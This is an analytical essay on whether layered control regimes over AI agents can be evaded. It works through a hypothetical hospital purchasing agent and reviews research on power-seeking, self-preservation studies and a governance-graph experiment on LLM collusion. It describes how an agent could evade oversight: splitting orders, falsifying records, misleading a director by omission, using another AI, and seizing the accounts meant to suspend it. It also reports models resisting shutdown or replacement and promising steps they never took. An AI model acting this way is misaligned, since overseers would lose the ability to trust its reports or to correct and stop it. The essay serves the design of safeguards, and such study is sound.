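# Can a layered control regime over a powerful AI system be evaded?

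## The proposal and what counts as evasion

A layered control regime is a set of constraints on an AI system, at several levels from its software to public law, that its designers intend to work as a whole even if some of them fail. A constraint is anything that limits what an agent does with the things around it, such as a rule, a password, a locked door or a supervisor who can refuse. Road safety already depends on a similar arrangement. Driver training, licences, traffic law, road layout and vehicle standards each reduce the risk of a driver killing a pedestrian. None of them is enough alone and each fails now and then, but most journeys end safely. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that several safeguards stand between a hazard and its victims, so that harm requires all of them to fail.

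### A web of constraints for AI

One broad version of the proposal appeared in "Controlling AGI Risk", a post by the user teasea on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss the dangers of AI. Teasea introduces it as *A theory of AGI safety based on constraints and affordances*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

The author thinks two camps have dominated work on the problem. One tries to build AI systems that reliably act in people's interest, and the other constrains the people who develop, deploy or use AI. The author considers both necessary but insufficient even together, because governance moves more slowly than the technology and the next system may not keep the values developers gave the last one. AI agents also use tools themselves, yet most thinking about risk treats AI as a tool that people use.

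The post borrows its vocabulary from the study of how people and equipment work together. An agent makes decisions and initiates actions. An object offers the agent possibilities for action, called affordances. Agents and objects working together for some purpose form a sociotechnical system, which may be as small as one person with one tool or as large as all people with all technology. An office chair affords sitting, spinning, rolling across the floor and, if it falls from a roof, injuring somebody. Bolting the chair to the floor would remove that last affordance. The shared understanding that people should not drop chairs on each other also constrains that use, though less firmly. Constraints range from hard physical ones to soft social ones, and societies combine them where the possible harm is serious.

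The author argues that societies built their existing controls for people, who have been the only agents in sociotechnical systems. These controls work through fear of prison and fines, the wish for approval, and physical obstacles. AI systems will soon act as agents in the same systems, but they have different attributes, and prison and disapproval look like unreliable deterrents for them. The author concludes that existing controls will prove inadequate and that societies must add a new layer of controls designed for the attributes of AI. Constraints could be placed on the sensors an agent needs to learn about the world, the actuators it needs to change it, the signal pathways between them, and every object the agent might use. The author concedes that nobody could afford to redesign every object, but hopes that a search across the whole of society will find enough constraints in time.

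The fact that AI and humans have different attributes does not by itself show that existing controls are inadequate for AI. A control fails on AI only if it depends on an attribute that AI lacks. Prison depends on a body and a lifetime, but a bank that refuses all payments above a limit stops an order regardless of who or what placed it. The premises support the more modest conclusion that somebody should identify which existing controls depend on human traits.

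One reader on the forum complained that the post boiled down to "someone will have to do something". Apart from the chair and the roads, the post names few concrete controls, and its definitions and axioms make the argument look like a proof, though some steps do not strictly follow. The author took the complaint well and promised a follow-up with examples, but in February 2026 the author's forum profile still showed only one post. A second reader thought that the two camps left out a good deal, including technical methods for keeping control of a system that has turned out to have the wrong aims. Probably the most serious objection, from the same reader, is that AI agents could form a sociotechnical system of their own, with no people in it. If that system served an AI's needs better than the human one, constraints spread throughout human society would do little to contain that AI.

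### The engineering ancestry

Safety engineers had worked out much of the missing detail for chemical plants, ferries and aircraft. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) depicts the control of a hazardous process as a stack of levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and, at the bottom, the work itself. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down the stack, and each level adds the detail that the level above could not supply. Logs, incident reports and accident analyses pass back up.

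Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a theory of accidents on a similar hierarchy in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In her account, each level imposes constraints on the level beneath it, and an accident shows that some level did not enforce them. Enforcement depends on feedback. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, list four things that a controller, human or machine, needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of how the process behaves, and a way to find out the process's state. The last is easy to get wrong. Leveson mentions major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators sent a command to a valve and their panel showed that it had moved when it had not, because the wiring sensed only that power had reached the valve. Delay is another weakness,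 since standards can take years to write and may lag behind the technology they govern.

Governance researchers have applied the same outlook to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* argues that even good evaluations of a model cannot by themselves prevent harm, because harm also depends on the technical and organisational setting in which people use the model.

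A chemical reactor, however, cannot influence its inspectors. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay that applies Leveson's book of the same title to AI, identifies this as the main difference between a reactor and a capable AI agent, which can in principle act on any level of the hierarchy above it, either because somebody directs it to or because it has an objective that its makers did not intend. AI safety is therefore partly a security problem, and designers must plan for an opponent as well as for breakdowns. The difference is one of degree, since companies also act on their regulators, and Leveson's own diagram of a regulated industry includes lobbying as one of the channels up to the legislature.

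### An example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The hospital is the agent's principal, meaning the party the agent acts for, and the agent's task is to keep the stockrooms full at the lowest cost. The hospital wants to avoid three harms: unsafe goods reaching patients, wasted money, and a gradual loss of its say over what it buys. It sets up the following regime.

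| Layer | What it does | Kind of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Forbid goods without a safety certificate and require a truthful reason for every order; the hospital suspends the agent after a serious breach | Penalty rule: a prohibition that the agent can break, backed by detection and a sanction |
| Spending permission | Lets the agent place orders of up to £5,000 on its own authority | Permission rule: the agent may take only listed or approved actions |
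| Network barrier | Connects the agent's computer to the ordering system and to forty suppliers, and to nothing else | Barrier: the option is absent, so there is nothing to disobey |
| Human approver | A purchasing manager accepts or refuses each order above £5,000 | Overseer |
| Auditor | An outside accountant checks a sample of orders against the stockroom every quarter | Overseer |
| Regulator | Sets conditions for hospitals that let software buy medical goods, and can fine the hospital or order it to switch the agent off | Overseer |

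An overseer is any person, body or program that watches the system and can refuse, stop or punish it. Leveson and Stephanopoulos's four conditions apply to every overseer. The purchasing manager has a goal and the power to refuse, but to use that power well she must also understand what the hospital needs and see what the agent is actually ordering. If she sees only the agent's own summary of an order, she is in much the same position as the operators with the valve.

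### Five routes of evasion

Evasion here means defeating the purpose of the regime, whether or not the agent breaks any rule. Rasmussen's studies of industrial work show why defining it as rule-breaking fails. He found that people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter, even in nuclear power stations, and that their departures are often sensible responses to workload and time pressure. Breaking a rule may therefore serve its purpose. Following rules may also defeat their purpose, as when civil servants deliberately bring an office to a halt by following every rule exactly. The purchasing agent can evade the regime in five ways.

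The agent can obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, the agent needs £14,000 worth of dressings and the manager is slow to approve large orders, so it places three orders of under £5,000 each. Each order is within its permission, and no human has looked at the purchase. A harmful action that the letter of the rules allows is a loophole. Human buyers know this loophole well, and finding it doesn't take great intelligence.

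The agent can break a rule without being detected. For example, it could buy gloves that have no safety certificate and record that they have one. The written rule covers this case, so detection depends on whether the auditor's sample includes that order and whether the auditor checks the gloves or only the record.

The agent can break a rule openly and escape the penalty. In a shortage, it buys the same gloves and logs the purchase, and the auditor reports it. But the hospital has already let its purchasing staff go and cannot do without the agent for a week, so nobody suspends it. A sanction can also fail because it comes too late to undo the harm or threatens something the agent doesn't value.

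The agent can get the rule or the permission changed. For example, it could show the hospital's director how much delay the approval step causes and recommend a limit of £50,000. This route is the hardest to judge, because every regime needs a way to amend its rules and the agent's figures may be correct. If the director understands what protection she is giving up and decides that it is worth it, this is a policy change rather than evasion. But if the agent left out figures that would have made her hesitate, it has evaded the regime even though she approved the change.

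Finally, the agent can act where the regime does not apply. One of the forty suppliers uses an AI sales agent that is not bound by the hospital's rules. The purchasing agent asks it to obtain goods from a manufacturer that the hospital has never approved, and the deal takes place on the supplier's computers, without any breach of the network barrier. The separate society of AI systems that worried the LessWrong reader is an extreme case of this route.

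The agent can easily combine these routes, and a fix for one may open another. For example, requiring more human approvals would catch the split orders but also give the agent a stronger argument for raising the limit.

### Possible, likely, preventable at a price

Arguments about control regimes often go wrong because one side is discussing whether evasion can happen and the other how often it will. Evasion is possible if at least one route is open to the system. That is plainly true for the hospital, as it is for nearly any regime that leaves an agent able to do useful work. The likelihood of evasion also depends on whether the agent looks for a route, whether it finds one, and whether an overseer steps in first. Adding layers may lower that likelihood a great deal, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. When someone points out that a clever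 enough system will find a gap, the reply that banks stay in business despite fraud addresses likelihood rather than possibility, and it assumes that the losses will be small enough for a bank to absorb. The likelihood of evasion that a hospital would accept if the only loss were wasted dressings would be far too high if the harm were irreversible.

Preventing evasion can also make an AI less useful. The hospital could cut the spending permission to zero and have the manager approve every order. That would end the order-splitting, but it would also remove most of the reason for having the agent. The same difficulty affects the most drastic barrier, cutting an AI off from the world. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that an AI must interact with the world to be of any use and that small interactions are hard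 to eliminate. Leveson sees a similar trade-off in ordinary engineering. A simple physical interlock has fewer ways to fail than a computer that monitors and reacts, but engineers often have good reasons to choose the computer, because it does more and adapts better.

### Why a system would look for a way round

The purchasing agent has no grudge against the hospital, but it might still work against its constraints. The usual explanation is that it would pursue instrumental goals, which help with almost any other aim. For example, an agent cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips if somebody has switched it off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue some of the same intermediate ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives his list as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking,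 better technology and more resources. For the purchasing agent, a higher spending limit, fewer audits and uninterrupted operation would all help to keep the stockrooms full.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that this argument tends to merge. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals. The second is that agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He finds that the leading arguments, both informal and mathematical, do not establish the third claim.

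His distinction is only partly reassuring because, while expecting catastrophe requires the third claim, evasion in general requires only a mild form of the second. An agent that splits an order to get its work done has sought a little extra freedom of action without intending to take over anything.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalises the idea mathematically. Tarsney imagines an agent that maximises its expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is instrumentally convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Power passes this test in several versions, so Tarsney thinks the thesis contains some truth. But the thesis often can't predict what an agent will choose, because many choices offer more of one kind of power and less of another, and nobody can tell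 which the agent will prefer without knowing its final goals. The purchasing agent, for example, might have to choose between a larger budget and a longer contract. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It therefore predicts more about the systems people worry about than about those a regime already confines to small choices.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some early experimental evidence of how models actually behave. In conversations of several turns, 15 models with access to tools made decisions that affected themselves, such as whether to report their own errors, give up permissions or hand their work to a replacement. An episode counted as self-preservation if the model acted to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining instead of doing what its principal needed.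 This happened in 26.4% of episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both Google models. This spread suggests that the tendency depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, and is not a fixed consequence of having goals. The scenarios deliberately put pressure on the models, so the average does not show how often self-preservation occurs in ordinary use.

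The study also weakens one of Thorstad's supporting points. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it said no and gave the right moral reasons. Zhang and colleagues scored models' actions as well as their answers, and found that models sometimes promised a step and never took it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more cautious. This review covers two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates the case for it as weakly plausible. In one study, a harmful act was the model's only way to preserve its goal, so the model may simply have been solving the problem it was given. Neither study examined slower and subtler behaviour, such as gathering resources or concealing abilities. This gap is important because persuading a director to raise a limit is also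 slow and subtle.

The EA Forum entry *Capability control method* follows Bostrom's book in giving the standard division between motivation selection, which shapes what an AI wants to do, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. *Option control* develops the idea of capability control further. An agent's options depend on both its environment and its capabilities, so a designer can change either. The hospital's network barrier changes the agent's environment, while choosing a model with no negotiating skill would change its capabilities.

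A layered control regime belongs mainly to the second half, and it appeals because it might hold even if developers have got the agent's motives wrong. But some controls in this half still depend on those motives. Bostrom's capability controls include incentive methods, which arrange the agent's surroundings so that behaving well serves its goals. The hospital's threat of suspension is one of these, and it restrains only an agent that would rather not be suspended, while the missing network connection restrains any agent for as long as the connection stays missing.

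## Penalties, permissions and barriers

The threat of suspension and the missing network connection fail for different reasons. The threat is a penalty rule, which attaches a possible punishment to some of the purchasing agent's available actions without removing any, while the missing connection is a barrier, which removes some of them.

A permission rule forbids any action that is not on the list or has not been approved, including actions nobody has mentioned, which a penalty rule would allow. The rule is only as effective as the means of stopping or punishing an agent that ignores it. If the £5,000 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can exceed it, and the hospital has to catch and punish it afterwards. If the ordering software rejects every larger order that lacks the manager's approval, a barrier enforces the same limit.

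### Rules one can break and walls one cannot

Lawyers distinguished penalties from barriers when they first asked how to govern the internet. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, describes four kinds of constraint on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world, natural or built. Law threatens punishment after the act, while architecture constrains the act as it happens, as a brick wall does. Online, software and hardware serve as architecture, for example when a site requires a password. *Regulation by Software* argues that software deserves its own category because it runs without further human decisions, prevents forbidden behaviour instead of punishing it, and is plastic. That plasticity is also a weakness in controlling AI, because anyone with the right access can rewrite a software barrier in minutes.

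The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the use of technology to rule out violations "technological management". One of his examples is a golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on its designated path. He argues that a norm guides people only while breaking it remains a practicable option. The golfer in such a cart isn't obeying anything, and Brownsword concludes that these devices are not normative at all. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) accept his premise but reply that the duties have moved to the people who design, install and control the technology. In the hospital, the duty concerning the network falls on the technician who configures it, not on the agent.

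Their definition of technological management also covers measures that make a violation "unfeasibly difficult". That standard is much weaker for AI than for golfers, because difficulty depends on who is trying. An obstacle that one model cannot get past may not be a barrier to its successor.

Computer scientists draw the same distinction for multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, often on behalf of different owners. They call the two approaches regimentation and enforcement. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) defines regimentation as making it impossible to violate a norm, and enforcement as responding after detecting that an agent has violated or fulfilled it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) adds that regimentation prevents the act, possibly at the expense of the agent's autonomy, while a sanction is meant to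 encourage the agent to comply in future. Even a sanction that achieves this comes after a violation.

### How barriers and permission rules fail

*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the formal design of institutions, names two drawbacks of barriers. They are feasible only if the designer can program the agent directly or put something physical in its way. They also leave no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. If all forty suppliers run out of a drug, the hospital's network barrier will keep the agent from reaching a forty-first that has it in stock. An override would allow such exceptions, but it would also restore the option that the barrier removed and make it available to anyone who can obtain or fake the necessary approval.

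A barrier also covers only the routes its builders thought of. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. The hospital has closed off the rest of the internet, but the connections it left open lead to suppliers that have their own connections. The builders may also have made mistakes on the routes the barrier does cover, and whether mathematical proof can rule those out is a separate question.

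Permission rules fail when individually harmless steps cause harm together. Each of the agent's three orders for dressings was on the list of things it could do alone. A list normally describes single actions, but the harm may come from a sequence of actions, their timing, or what another party does next. A short list still leaves fewer combinations to worry about, which is why designers often propose permission lists as an answer to loopholes.

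The list also tends to grow, because somebody has a reason to add an entry each time it blocks something useful, and few people have an equally pressing reason to remove one. Law has long controlled some conduct in advance. Ződi and Bódig contrast traditional law, which mostly lets people choose how to comply and corrects violations afterwards, with "compliance" regulation, such as building safety standards and professional qualification requirements. Compliance regulation fixes much more of the conduct beforehand and leaves less room for disputes about what the rule requires. That suits an AI agent whose mistakes would be serious, but somebody must give approval before the agent can do anything useful, and again when circumstances change.

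### What stands behind a penalty

A penalty rule works only if somebody notices the breach, attributes it to the right agent and imposes a sanction that the agent minds. If the agent refuses the sanction, a further norm has to cover the refusal. In an example from the dissertation *Governing Governance*, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket must pay a fine, and if the passenger refuses to pay, the guard throws the passenger off the train.

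A series of penalties has to end in a step that works without the offender's cooperation. Otherwise, an offender who ignores every penalty will never have to stop. Throwing somebody off a train is such a step, because it removes the option of travelling instead of threatening a further penalty. For the purchasing agent, the last step is to cut off its access to the ordering system.

Barriers in turn depend on penalties aimed at people. Lessig points out that law often acts indirectly, by changing one of the other constraints. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax it, advertise against it or make manufacturers reduce the nicotine in cigarettes. The hospital's regulator acts much like the nicotine rule's author if it fines any hospital that runs a purchasing agent on an open network. This penalty rule gives the hospital a reason to keep the agent on a closed network, which is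 a barrier for the agent. If the fine is small or inspections are rare, the hospital may remove that barrier even though the agent has done nothing.

No designer gets every norm right at the start, so multi-agent research also studies how to revise norms. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) sketches a supervision system in which one component monitors agents and sanctions violations. A second component receives the record of violations and information on whether the whole system is meeting its objectives, then decides whether to change the norms. If patients were receiving unsafe gloves although the agent had broken no rule, the hospital would need a stricter rule. If the agent often broke a rule and no harm followed, the rule might be unnecessary.

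Revising a norm can be computationally hard. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) starts from records of agents' behaviour, each labelled by whether it served the system's objective. It proves that finding a norm that sorts these records correctly is NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change to an existing norm that would do so. This means a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The result concerns the worst case, so it won't stop a hospital from closing the order-splitting loophole. The labels are probably a bigger problem when an agent is evasive. Overseers can label only the misconduct they recognise, so they will revise the rules in response to the clumsiest violations.

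### The governance graph

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) combine penalties, permissions and barriers in one design for governing groups of AI agents while they work. They argue that training cannot guarantee that a capable model will keep to its principles when breaking them would serve its goals, so they place the constraints outside the model, in what they call a governance graph.

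The graph shows the standings an agent can have and the moves between them. Each point is a state, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, with a list of the actions still available to an agent in that state. Each arrow is a transition between states. A transition applies when observable behaviour meets its condition, and it cannot apply to the same agent again until a waiting period has passed. Some transitions tighten restrictions, and others return the agent to good standing.

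A public document, the manifest, sets out the states, transitions, prohibitions and sanctions in a form that software can read. Agents, operators and auditors can consult it beforehand. A program called the Oracle compares public records, such as logs of actions and messages, with the manifest and identifies violations. A second program, the Controller, imposes the sanction and moves the agent to its new state. Neither program needs access to the model's internals, so the same manifest can govern agents from different developers.

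The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended. A single violation suspends the purchasing agent, and after a fixed time it becomes active again. Pierucci and colleagues object that a trivial slip has the same consequence as systematic fraud, and that an aggressive agent may decide that violations are worth an occasional suspension. A third state, for warnings, allows a milder first response, and a fourth adds fines. But somebody has to calibrate and check every setting, and the number of settings rises from roughly three with two states to eighteen or more with four.

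The framework's manifest uses a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. A full rule has five parts: who it applies to, whether they must, may or must not act, what the action is, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't comply. "The agent orders gloves when less than a week's supply is left" has only an actor, an action and a condition, which Crawford and Ostrom call a strategy. "The agent must order only certified gloves" is a norm because it adds an obligation. Adding a penalty, such as "or else the hospital suspends it", makes the norm a rule.

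By this test, the principles that developers train into a model or write into its instructions are norms, and whether the model follows them depends on its dispositions. The governance graph is supposed to turn them into rules by adding the "or else". But writing down a consequence doesn't ensure that it happens, as the case of the uncertified gloves showed.

The design limits which actions an agent can take in each state, so it does more than impose fines. Suspension takes away some of the agent's options, which makes it a barrier as well as a penalty. But an agent commits its first violation while it is still active and has its full range of actions, so suspension comes too late if that violation causes irreversible harm. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that content moderation may need a rapid two-state response because a gradual one could allow irreversible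 harm.

They also claim that the graph scales better. Verifying agents one by one is not enough, because two well-behaved agents may behave badly together, and a population of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs. The graph needs verifying only once, after which the work of monitoring grows in proportion to the number of agents. This seems too favourable to the graph, because one of the properties to verify is that the sanctions exceed what agents can gain by deviating, which depends on the agents. A new agent that can gain more from a violation than any earlier one may invalidate the check even if the graph hasn't changed.

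### How large a sanction must be

In its formal argument, *Institutional AI* subtracts the sanction for an agent's action from the agent's original payoff. If the sanction for breaking the rules is larger than the most that any agent could gain by breaking them, no agent can do better by doing so while the others comply.

This assumes that the sanction always follows the violation. Suppose instead that a violation brings the agent a gain *g*, and that the agent suffers a sanction costing it *S* with probability *p*. On average, breaking the rule changes its payoff by *g* − *pS*. An agent that maximises its expected payoff will therefore comply only if the expected sanction outweighs the gain:

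*p* × *S* > *g*

A companion paper whose title also begins *Institutional AI* does include the probability in almost exactly this form (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026).

Take a violation worth 10 to the purchasing agent. If detection and punishment are certain, a sanction of just over 10 is enough. If the auditor catches half of all violations, the sanction must exceed 20, and if she catches one in ten, it must exceed 100. (If the hospital also takes back the 10, that counts towards the sanction.)

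Harsher sanctions can make up for weak detection only up to a point, because sanctions have a maximum. Suppose the worst the hospital can do is switch the agent off for good, and the agent counts this as a loss of 60. The hospital can then deter a violation worth 10 to the agent only if the probability of punishment is above one in six. The agent may be able to push the probability below that by hiding its tracks, and the hospital has no harsher sanction to compensate. An agent that already expects to be switched off has nothing more to lose from another violation.

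The size of *S* also depends on the agent. Pierucci and colleagues want compliance to be the best response "regardless of internal preferences", but an institution can lower an agent's payoff only indirectly, by taking money, withdrawing permissions or halting the agent, and *S* measures how much the agent minds. If an agent cares about its current task but not about operating tomorrow, a suspension that starts tomorrow will not deter it, though the suspension will still act as a barrier once it starts.

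Another gap arises when agents cooperate. The framework paper shows that no single agent gains by deviating while the rest comply, but two agents that deviate together may each gain more than either could alone. Such collusion is one of the dangers the framework is meant to address. The companion paper avoids this gap by requiring the expected sanction to match the extra profit from collusion.

Deterrence fails if a successful violation leaves the punisher unable to act. Suppose the purchasing agent could take control of the accounts through which the hospital would suspend it. The hospital might detect this immediately and with certainty but be unable to respond. The *p* in the inequality is the probability that the agent is sanctioned, which requires more than detection. If an attempt is certain to succeed, *p* is zero, so no sanction is large enough to deter it.

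If the attempt might fail, the threat can still deter the agent. Let *q* be the probability of success, and suppose the agent gains *g* if it succeeds and suffers *S* if it fails. It complies only if (1 − *q*) × *S* is greater than *q* × *g*. With a gain of 10, a sanction of just over 1 deters an agent that has a 10% chance of success. At 50% the sanction must exceed 10, at 90% it must exceed 90, and at 99% it must exceed 990. Small penalties can therefore deter weak agents, but a given penalty becomes less effective as agents become more capable. The gain is also likely to exceed 10, because an agent that has disposed of its punisher can take whatever the other rules kept from it. If the gain is 1,000, even the agent with a 10% chance requires a sanction above 111.

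Such an agent could use the captured accounts to get past a barrier and reconnect itself to the wider internet, but the barrier fails only if the agent has the power to open it.

Osmond (2026) gives a favourable account of the framework in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, but notes that it assumes there is an authority able to impose sanctions. Decentralised finance, where programs on a shared ledger handle money without a central operator, has no such authority. Osmond adds that agents able to modify their own tools and strategies might develop capabilities that make existing sanctions ineffective. He offers no experiment to support this, but it follows from the inequality, since new capabilities can lower *p*, raise *g*, or both.

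### A test in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the governance graph on a well-defined kind of misconduct in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Earlier research had found that language models running two such firms, with two products to sell, tended to divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product and leaving the other to its competitor. Nobody had told the models to do this, and they could not communicate directly.

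The new experiment used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six configurations. In three, the same model ran both firms, and in the other three, different models competed. In every round, each model saw the recent market history and its own notes, then chose its quantities. Its instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The researchers ran each configuration 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

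One regime had no rules against collusion. In another, the instructions banned collusion, market division and restricting output, with a warning that the firm's decisions might be monitored. The third used a governance graph. Its Oracle checked for firms changing their output in step, suspiciously rigid quantities, products dominated by one firm and firms specialising in one product. Its Controller could issue a warning, fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market for several rounds. Firms could regain good standing by changing their behaviour, and every round they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

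The researchers graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the levels that independent competition would produce.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

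The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, while the written ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when GPT-5 Mini ran both. This difference between the graph and the ban supports the distinction between norms and rules, at least for models whose main instruction is to make money. The text of the ban also told each firm to maximise its own profit, so the models had to weigh one part of the text against another.

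The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It would have had little to do if the threat of penalties had been enough, so the improvement did not come mainly from that threat alone. Many firms seem to have drifted towards collusion, then changed course after a warning or a fine. Such correction works in a market with many rounds, where one bad round does limited damage.

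It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to the sanctions. Firms in trouble received notices with advice to diversify across products and avoid lasting market division, which is close to an instruction to lower their collusion score. The written ban also named market division, but it did not give firms regular feedback on how they were doing. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the penalties from that of the advice.

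The measures of success overlap with the signals the Oracle monitored, since both rely on specialisation and concentration. Two firms that each made a little of both products and kept prices high by underproducing would hardly register on the collusion scale. Profits fell by about 16% under the graph compared with the regime without rules, but the fines account for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and call for tests with more firms and open communication between them.

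The market was small and simulated, and the people who tested the framework had also designed it. The most important limit for the question of evasion is that firms could only submit quantities, which everybody could see. They could not falsify the record, refuse to pay a fine, tamper with the Oracle or amend the manifest. Detection was therefore likely, and no firm could remove the punisher. These conditions make the deterrence inequality easiest to satisfy.

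## The comparison with the control of people

Human societies lack most of the advantages of that simulated market. People falsify records, bribe inspectors and lobby for changes in the rules, yet most of them pay for their groceries and stop at red lights. If law and administration can keep order among millions of people with so many opportunities to misbehave, the same methods might work on AI agents. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

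1. Law and administration control people, including many who are cleverer than any one official who deals with them.
2. AI agents resemble those people in the respects that make control work.
3. A similar regime can therefore control AI agents.

The second premise requires AI agents to resemble people in whatever makes people obey the law. AI agents read instructions, make plans and negotiate, as people do, but none of these abilities explains why people obey the law.

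Johnston (2023), in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, makes the argument with few reservations. Law has kept societies working for thousands of years, and people have learned a great deal about drafting, enforcing and disputing rules. Anyone can read a law, but the rules a neural network learns from examples are hard to read. Laws also adapt to context. For example, hockey players may hit each other in ways that would be assault outside the arena. Johnston holds that law applies to every intelligent system regardless of its design, including a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best human minds).

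A legislature can impose a duty on anything, but the duty restrains only an agent that accepts it or that somebody can force to comply. Johnston recognises this, and requires effective detection and enforcement whenever an agent breaches its duty. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that requirement. He also wants developers to instil the law in AI systems themselves, which is a different safeguard from controlling them externally.

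### How completely law controls people

Officials routinely control people who are cleverer than they are. A tax inspector can check the return of a surgeon who is cleverer than she is, because his hospital has already sent her a record of his salary. This control is much more complete in some cases than in others. Tax is a good area in which to measure it, because the US government estimates what people owe as well as what they pay.

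According to the IRS (2024), the US tax authority, taxpayers owed roughly $4.6 trillion for 2022 and paid 85% of it voluntarily and on time. The remaining $696 billion is the gross tax gap. Late payments and enforcement should recover about $90 billion of that, which would raise the share eventually paid to 86.9% and leave $606 billion unpaid. These are still the latest figures, and Barry Johnson complains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* (2026) that the update due in autumn 2025 has not appeared.

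The 85% figure is less reliable than it looks. The IRS projected it from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, assuming that people still misreport at the same rate. The agency also lacks good data on digital assets, illegal income and some kinds of business. And the tax gap covers only tax people legally owe, so it leaves out whatever they save through lawful avoidance.

Much of the gap isn't deliberate cheating. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the annual loss from fraud, meaning wilful misrepresentation, at $116 billion to $304 billion, or about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. Even at the top of that range, more than half of the 15% shortfall must come from something else, such as mistakes or people who report their tax correctly but don't pay it on time.

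Compliance depends heavily on what the authorities can see. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) compares the misreporting rates for three kinds of income. The misreporting rate is understated income minus overstated income, as a share of the income people should have reported.

| Type of income | Misreporting rate |
|---|---|
| A third party reports it to the IRS and withholds the tax, as employers do with wages | 1% |
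| A third party reports it but does not withhold tax | 6% |
| Third parties report little or nothing, as with the profits of many sole traders | 55% |

Differences in honesty probably explain only a small part of this, because many people have both kinds of income and the rates are very far apart. Sole traders do make more innocent mistakes, since their accounts are more complicated, and people who want to hide income may prefer to work for themselves. Withholding works much like a barrier, because the employee never holds the money. A third-party report leaves the money in the taxpayer's hands but makes detection likely, which raises *p* in the deterrence inequality.

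This is encouraging for layered control because it suggests that a well-placed record can do more than good character to prevent misreporting. For example, the hospital could have suppliers send their invoices straight to the auditor, and could withhold payment until the stockroom confirms each delivery. The same figures are a reason for caution about any layer that relies on the agent's own account of what it did, because people misreport more than half of their least visible income even in a country with courts, prisons and a large tax agency.

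The third party must also have no reason to lie for its reports to be reliable. An employer has little to gain from understating wages, which it can deduct from its taxable profit. If the purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent were copies of the same model, their interests might not be opposed in this way, and the invoice would be weaker evidence.

So the first premise is true if "control" means that most people comply most of the time, but false if it means that hardly anybody gets away with anything. A government can tolerate losing 13% of its tax, but preventing irreversible harm requires something closer to the second standard.

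### What makes people controllable

Most people would not poison a colleague even if they were certain of getting away with it. Internalised norms like this prevent much wrongdoing without any enforcement. They may explain why people report nearly half of the income that the IRS has little information about, though fear of an audit surely helps. Developers try to train similar norms into AI models, often with some success, but a layered regime that relied on those norms would fail if the training failed. A large office also usually contains somebody scrupulous enough to report a thief, whereas a thousand copies of one model share the same scruples and blind spots.

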